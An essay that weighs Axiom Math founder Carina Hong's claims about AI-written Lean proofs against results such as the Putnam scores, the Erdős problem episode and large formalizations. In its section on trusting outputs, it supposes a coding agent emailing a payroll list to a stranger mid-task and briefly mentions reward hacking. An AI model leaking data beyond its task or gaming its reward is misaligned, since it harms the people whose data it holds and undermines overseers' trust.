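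The size of that gap suggests that much of the improvement comes from letting a model work with Lean, and less from specializing the model for mathematics. One of the four systems runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents using general models proved every theorem in another verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. These results support Hong's claim that Lean's feedback is valuable, but weaken the case that Axiom needs its own specialized prover to benefit from that feedback.

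Verina's programs are also much simpler than commercial software. The median program is nine lines long and the longest is 38. Ye and colleagues say that such simple, standalone problems do not fully represent real verification projects. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 conditions from program verification, no model in the results that *Eureka* compiles proved more than 3%.

### A circuit too large for the usual tools

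Hong gave only one hardware example, telling Madrona that Axiom's prover had verified part of a circuit that an industry-standard checker could not verify. She added that it was a small local part, not a whole chip.

Such checkers search automatically for a way the circuit could break a rule. This is difficult because a circuit can be in so many states. An 8-bit counter has 256 possible values, but a 64-bit counter has about 18 quintillion. When the search becomes too large, engineers often shrink the counter and check the smaller version, which does not prove that the result holds for the full-size one.

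A proof can cover every state without checking each one. Suppose a 64-bit counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step. It can never hold an odd number, because 0 is even, adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, and the counter returns to 0 when it passes its largest value. Standard checkers can handle a case this simple because they also use shortcuts of this kind, but they struggle when the useful pattern is harder to find. A prover might be better at finding it.

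Hong said the proof for the customer's circuit took hundreds of lines of Lean, while most of AxiomProver's Putnam proofs took thousands and some of its research proofs took tens of thousands. She concluded that the system was already more capable than this customer needed. But proof length is only a rough guide to difficulty, and Hong did not name the circuit, the checker or the property that Axiom proved.

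The commercial opportunity is easier to see. Hong estimates that verifying a chip takes three to four times as long as designing it, and three to four times as many people. A company can fix a software bug with an update, but it can't change the circuits in a chip it has already made.

### Saying what should be true

Hong conceded to Latent Space that "anything that can be specified can be proven," but "humans are bad at specifying everything we want." Byron Cook had made the same point on the October panel, and added that a chatbot's developers might realize after deploying it that their formal version of the rules was slightly wrong, and then fix it.

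This could easily happen in the Verina example. If the specification didn't say what should happen to the elements after the removed one, a program that turned [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into [1, 2, 0, 0] would meet it, because the result is one element shorter and everything before position 2 is unchanged. Lean would accept a proof that the program was correct.

Hong proposes having AI help write the specification. It could suggest unusual cases with a question like "have you thought about this case?", in ZenML's words. An author shown [1, 2, 0, 0] would notice the missing rule and add it. The Indie Feed's *Axiom Math* (2026) mentions a related method, in which a language model generates tests that help propose a specification.

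This should catch many mistakes, but only if the AI suggests the right cases. Jon Turow, the Madrona partner who hosted the October panel, compared ordinary bug-hunting to being a goalie who tries to stop everything that could go wrong. Formal proof was supposed to end that work. Hong's method still requires someone to do it for the specification, but the specification is usually shorter than the program.

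Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a similar Lean benchmark, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's developers had accepted. If specialists make that many mistakes with short, well-described functions, ordinary companies will probably make more with large systems. But AI agents wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the entries, which is encouraging for Hong's answer. Sometimes an agent's specification and the benchmark's reflected different but defensible readings of the same description, and a proof can't show which reading the customer wanted.

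Taken literally, the first half of Hong's remark is also false. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The more relevant limit for software is Rice's theorem, from the 1950s. It means that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

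To see why, suppose an algorithm could always determine whether a program returns 0 for every input. For any program P, we could write a new program that ignores its own input, runs P, and then returns 0. The new program always returns 0 if P eventually stops, and never returns anything if P runs forever. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

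Hong replied that Axiom needs to verify only "the majority of useful programs", according to The Indie Feed. A system could either produce a program with a proof or report that the task was too hard for now. This is a good answer because a company needs a proof only for the program it plans to use, and an AI that writes the program can choose a version that is easy to prove correct. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but this approach doesn't need one.

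The length of the proofs is a more practical limit. ZenML puts the ratio at about 20 lines of proof per line of code, so a million-line program would need about 20 million lines at that ratio. That is less than half the length of Axiom's later proof of the classification of finite simple groups. But Axiom had not established how the ratio changes as programs get larger.

### Trusting the output and not the model

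Hong has said little about AI safety, but on TBPN she contrasted verified AI with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to TBPN Digest, she would trust a model's outputs once they had been verified, without looking into how the model produced them.

A correct proof is just as correct if an unreliable or even hostile model wrote it. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, said that people need to trust only Lean's kernel. They can also run a proof through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

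But the guarantee covers only the properties in the specification. The proof for the list program doesn't cover how long the program takes to run or what it does with a position outside the list. The proof also applies only to a mathematical model of the program, so a faulty compiler or chip could still produce the wrong result.

The guarantee covers even less of what an AI agent does. Suppose a company asks an agent to write payroll software and prove that every employee receives the right amount. The proof would not stop the agent from emailing the salary list to a stranger while it worked. The company could run the agent in a restricted environment and prove that no data can leave it, which would help regardless of what the agent was trying to do. But there is no agreed formal definition of misleading a user, so Lean cannot check for it. Interpretability researchers hope to learn why a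 model behaves as it does and whether it might behave differently elsewhere. Checking a model's output answers neither question, so verified AI can complement their work but not replace it.

Neither Hong nor McIlwain brought up misuse, loss of control or AI regulation in the spring Madrona interview. The MAD Podcast came closer to these topics with a segment on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. ZenML's notes mention regulation mainly as a source of customers, who would choose verified agents for regulated work because the agents performed well, whether or not the law required them. The notes also use the word "alignment" for teaching a model to share mathematicians' taste for elegant proofs, rather than in safety researchers' sense of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

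## How her claims compare with results up to December 2026

Hong's best-known evidence that AxiomProver could do mathematics was its perfect score on the December 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students. The exam has twelve problems worth ten points each, and students attempt them in two three-hour sessions. Hong told Madrona that more than half of the roughly 4,000 entrants score zero. She scored 39 herself, which was enough for an award.

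### Eight problems, then twelve

Accounts of Axiom's score differ mostly because they use different cutoff times. An official proctor gave the company the problems as each session began on December 6. AxiomProver had written complete Lean proofs for eight of them by the end of the exam, according to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). It solved the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. At ten points per proof, that makes 80 points by the end of the exam and 120 in total. A figure of 90 also circulated, probably because early reports such as *AxiomProver AI Achieves Top-Tier Autonomous Success on Putnam Mathematics Competition* (2025) credited the system with nine problems during the exam.

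Hong compared AxiomProver's 120 with 110 for the best student and 103 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the best result for a general model writing informal proofs. She called this the first time a formal system had beaten an informal one. But the student had six hours, while AxiomProver spent 518 minutes, more than eight and a half hours, on problem A5 alone. When the exam ended, AxiomProver had 80 points, fewer than either rival. Even that is slightly generous by students' rules, because Axiom Math lists 185 minutes for problem A2 without marking it as late, and students hand in the first six problems after 180. Latent Space pointed out that nobody knows what the others would have scored with more time.

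Lean proofs are also graded more strictly than written ones, because an incomplete formal proof earns no points while an incomplete written one can earn a few. So the scores can't show who was better, but they do show that by the end of 2025 a formal system could completely prove every problem on a very hard exam, which Hong said people had doubted when Axiom started. This didn't require a specialized model, since another team later proved all twelve problems in Lean with an agent built on general-purpose models.

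The proofs are more informative than the score. Problem A4 asks how small 2,025 matrices arranged in a circle can be if each commutes with its two neighbors but with none of the others. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. Axiom's mathematicians found examples for circles of up to ten matrices, but no general method. AxiomProver chose matrices that project space at right angles onto a line. Two such projections commute only if their lines are the same or perpendicular, so the task becomes finding 2,025 lines in three-dimensional space, each perpendicular only to its neighbors. Such lines exist, so 3-by-3 matrices are enough.

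Hong later told Latent Space that Lean could not produce constructions, so Axiom also built separate tools for mathematical discovery. In this case, however, the prover found a construction that her colleagues had missed.

### Two Erdős problems and a result from 1936

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and a public website tracks which are still open. In late 2025 Axiom said it had solved two of them, numbers 124 and 481. Business Insider reported that the problems had "eluded mathematicians for decades".

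The mathematical physicist John Baez objected, pointing out that David Klarner had solved problem 481 in 1982 and that Axiom had solved only an easy, misstated version of problem 124 (Baez, 2025). He soon corrected his post because Harmonic had announced AI solutions to both problems first.

The misstatement in number 124 is small but makes a great difference. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

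In the easy version, 1 counts as a power of every base, so the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By Brown's criterion, such a list can produce every positive whole number if it starts with 1 and each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. The list meets this condition because, for any entry *x* above 1, the powers of *d* smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), and adding these sums for all the bases gives at least *x* − 1. Without the 1s, the list starts at 3, so the criterion no longer applies. That harder version was still open when Baez wrote.

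Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, warned on the Lean community's forum on November 30, 2025, that people assessing a claimed solution needed to check that the formal statement was correct and that nobody had already solved the problem (Buzzard, 2025).

Hong told Latent Space that Axiom had trusted Harmonic's review of the literature. Axiom was a young company that wanted to try its system on problems a competitor had solved, and it did not expect to succeed. "We were both wrong," she said, because the problem had been solved before. Her account is fair for number 481 but does not quite cover number 124, where the difficulty was the problem's wording.

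She then brought up a second mistake that the hosts had not asked about. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) concerns numbers that no square larger than 1 divides. A dead end is one that loses this property whichever digit someone adds to its end. AxiomProver received the problem without the answer, worked out a formula for a constant that describes these dead ends in any number base, and proved it in Lean. After the paper came out, a commenter pointed to an old forum post, which cited a 1936 result that settled the question. Hong said "we should own it" and said Axiom had been extremely careful since the Erdős episode.

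Lean could not have caught this, because the proofs were correct. A correct proof of an old result is still some evidence of ability, though weaker evidence if the models underneath AxiomProver had seen the earlier solution in training. The episode matters more for Hong's claim that verification lets knowledge compound, because mathematicians also need to know whether a result is new. Axiom still relied on searching the literature to determine that, and Hong called that search a hard problem.

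### The papers and the journals

The papers Axiom posted in February 2026 differ in how much AxiomProver contributed. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), AxiomProver received only a plain-language statement of the main new theorem, an estimate in number theory, and proved it in Lean. The paper combines this theorem with published work by mathematicians from Euler onward, which it cites. For *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), AxiomProver found the key reformulation and the proof strategy. The Lean check that the paper describes covers one lemma, and the paper includes the formal statement so that readers can compare it with the informal one.

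Writing the articles still took people real work. The prover's argument for the primes paper did not at first glance resemble the published explanation, and the paper says that turning Lean into prose is not "a matter of reformatting".

Most of these papers report successes, so they give little evidence of how often AxiomProver fails. *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (2026) is more informative, reporting that the system formalized and proved six of ten conjectures without help. That is a good result for unaided work on new conjectures, but the sample is small and the authors chose the problems.

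The company told Axios that by late May, five leading journals had accepted papers containing AxiomProver's proofs. Hong says peer review takes about two years, so this was fast for a company that had started work the previous July. Acceptance also means that referees found the results new and interesting enough to publish, which Lean can't check. Axios did not name the journals, though, so outsiders can't judge how strict their standards were.

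The later work looks more like a partnership. *Rogers–Ramanujan identities from the geometry of Xᵃ=Yᵇ* (September 2026), the third paper in a series, fully proves a conjecture for which the first two offered evidence. People and AxiomProver searched the literature, ran numerical experiments and rejected many strategies before finding one that worked. The authors say they set the direction at every stage. This is closer to the collaboration Hong described to Turing Post than to the picture of a machine that gets a problem in the evening and returns a proof the next day.

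### Why the large laboratories stopped

Hong's forecast about rivals grew out of her explanation of their past. She told Madrona that formal mathematics had begun at several large companies and faded at each:

- **Google.** Researchers published work on an older proof language from 2016, and in 2021 a DeepMind intern began applying AI to geometry out of personal interest. AlphaProof then scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. After that, she said, the team working on informal mathematics with Gemini took over.
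- **OpenAI.** A small group built GPT-f, an early prover, and miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school problems. She said the work lost support after Elon Musk left.
- **Meta.** Leading researchers left to found the French company Mistral. Some of those who stayed later joined Axiom.

Her account of OpenAI has the order wrong, since Musk left the company's board in 2018 and GPT-f appeared in 2020. But the broader pattern is plausible. McIlwain suggested that the projects had come before there was a market for them. Hong put more weight on office politics, telling Latent Space that a researcher's project can end because "your VP lost some political fight". She argued that a startup with a single purpose could stay with a problem for longer. Her friends in the field had presumably told her such stories, but her argument was also a recruiting pitch, as she was competing with these companies for staff.

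She had long been skeptical of the laboratories' results. In spring 2025 she said that rivals' models were good at answering questions but not at proving the answers, according to The Information. According to Latent Space's show notes from June 2026, she suggested that the leading laboratories still did not train models to write Lean proofs directly. She was more guarded in the recording itself, made in March. When asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI used formal verification, she said she had heard rumors that she probably shouldn't repeat on the record. But she said firmly that an informal system would not be the route to superintelligence in mathematics, and that if Axiom succeeded, the laboratories would all return to formal work.

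Weeks later, in May 2026, Google researchers described AlphaProof Nexus in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. The basic version runs several copies of an agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model. Each copy drafts a proof and revises it using Lean's error messages, as AxiomProver does. The system solved nine Erdős problems. This shows that a general-purpose model in a fairly simple loop could do research mathematics in Lean, which Axiom had built a specialist system to do. It does not disprove what the show notes reported, because Google may have trained Gemini specially for Lean.

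### The Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

General-purpose models soon went much further. In May, OpenAI announced that one had solved the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ono told Axios that this was "complementary, but different" from Axiom's work, because Axiom paired ordinary papers with machine-checked proofs.

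Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on July 19, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map has a polynomial inverse, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse.

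A counterexample of this kind hardly needs Lean, because a reader can compute the determinant with ordinary algebra and then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The counterexample came from a general model. Since the hard part is finding the map, the result supports Hong's interest in discovery tools more than her case for formal proof.

On Latent Space in March, Hong discussed what might happen if an AI produced a correct Lean proof of a million lines. Her example was the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproven 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. She insisted that the case was "completely hypothetical" and asked the hosts not to cut that disclaimer. On November 20, Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude.

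People could not have refereed a proof of that length in any reasonable time. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This strongly supports Hong's argument that when AI produces more mathematics than people can read, a computer must check it. It also supports her prediction that informal reasoning alone would not be enough, since the result mathematicians most wanted to be sure of came as a Lean proof.

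On the Latent Space episode, Hong had also predicted that people would still want to understand such a proof. A version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, as described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version is a step toward a proof people can understand, but it is still far too long to read comfortably.

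The proof is evidence against her other bet, on specialized models, because Claude is a general model. In Harvey's summary, part of her case for specializing was that skill in mathematics transfers to code but not the other way round. By March she had dropped that claim, telling Latent Space that coding does transfer to mathematics and asking only why a company would not "push it directly". The Riemann proof suggests that a laboratory that sells coding models may not need to, because it already has the money, the data and a model that can write Lean.

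The results don't refute Hong's narrower argument that Lean's exact feedback would let Axiom do more with less computing power. She granted the Latent Space hosts that a laboratory with infinite resources could by definition keep going indefinitely, but said a startup couldn't work that way. The famous results can't test her argument because, as Epoch AI points out, companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how far experts guided the search. In Epoch's own controlled test on open Erdős problems in Lean, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. General models can evidently solve some very hard problems, but that doesn't show they do so efficiently or reliably.

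AxiomProver is also less specialized than it sounds in the argument. Hong described it as an ensemble of models that Axiom makes by further training existing base models, preferably open-source ones. Some users of AXLE, Axiom's free Lean tools, had told her that their favorite setup was Claude plus AXLE, which gave them the benefit of Lean without Axiom's prover.

### Fifty-nine million lines

Axiom's own results improved quickly over the same months. Hong had told Latent Space that the real breakthrough at the International Mathematical Olympiad was AlphaProof's score of 28 in 2024, not the gold-medal scores of 35 in 2025. She said that AI could solve everything except combinatorics in both years, and that the 2025 exam had one combinatorics problem instead of two. AxiomProver scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 problems, with no exception for combinatorics.

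The larger achievements were formalizations. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. For the Lean version released in October, Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

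Most of the mistakes the team found in the published work were minor, such as typographical errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team had to use a different argument because a published one had a problem. The classification still holds. Mathematicians had relied on it for decades, so these findings are strong evidence that machine checking can find problems that experts miss. They are also better evidence for verification than anything Hong could cite in her interviews, where she had to argue mostly from exam scores and analogies.

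The project is weaker evidence about AI's ability to create mathematics. The agents had thousands of pages to follow and started from a blueprint, a plan that breaks a large proof into smaller results. In March, Hong had told Latent Space that people still wrote the blueprints for projects of this kind, and that generating them automatically would be a bottleneck. The project produced one new result in group theory, but most of the work was autoformalization.

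In November Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* gives the Lean version's length as about 16 million lines. The release addresses a weakness Hong had admitted in March, when she said that AxiomProver would probably do badly in fields where Lean's library lacked the basic definitions. People and AI systems can now state and prove new results in algebraic geometry without first formalizing its foundations. Axiom has also linked each Lean entry to the matching passage in the original text, which may partly answer Bessis's complaint about formal proofs that nobody can use. The release's usefulness will depend on whether mathematicians outside the company build on it.

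Neither project shows whether Axiom was right to focus on specialized models. The home page for the finite simple groups proof lists 31 contributors but doesn't mention which AI model was used. The speed of the work is good evidence for Hong's approach if the agents ran mainly on models that Axiom had trained for Lean. If they ran on a general model from one of the large laboratories, the credit belongs to Lean, that model and the engineers who kept dozens of agents working on the same proof.
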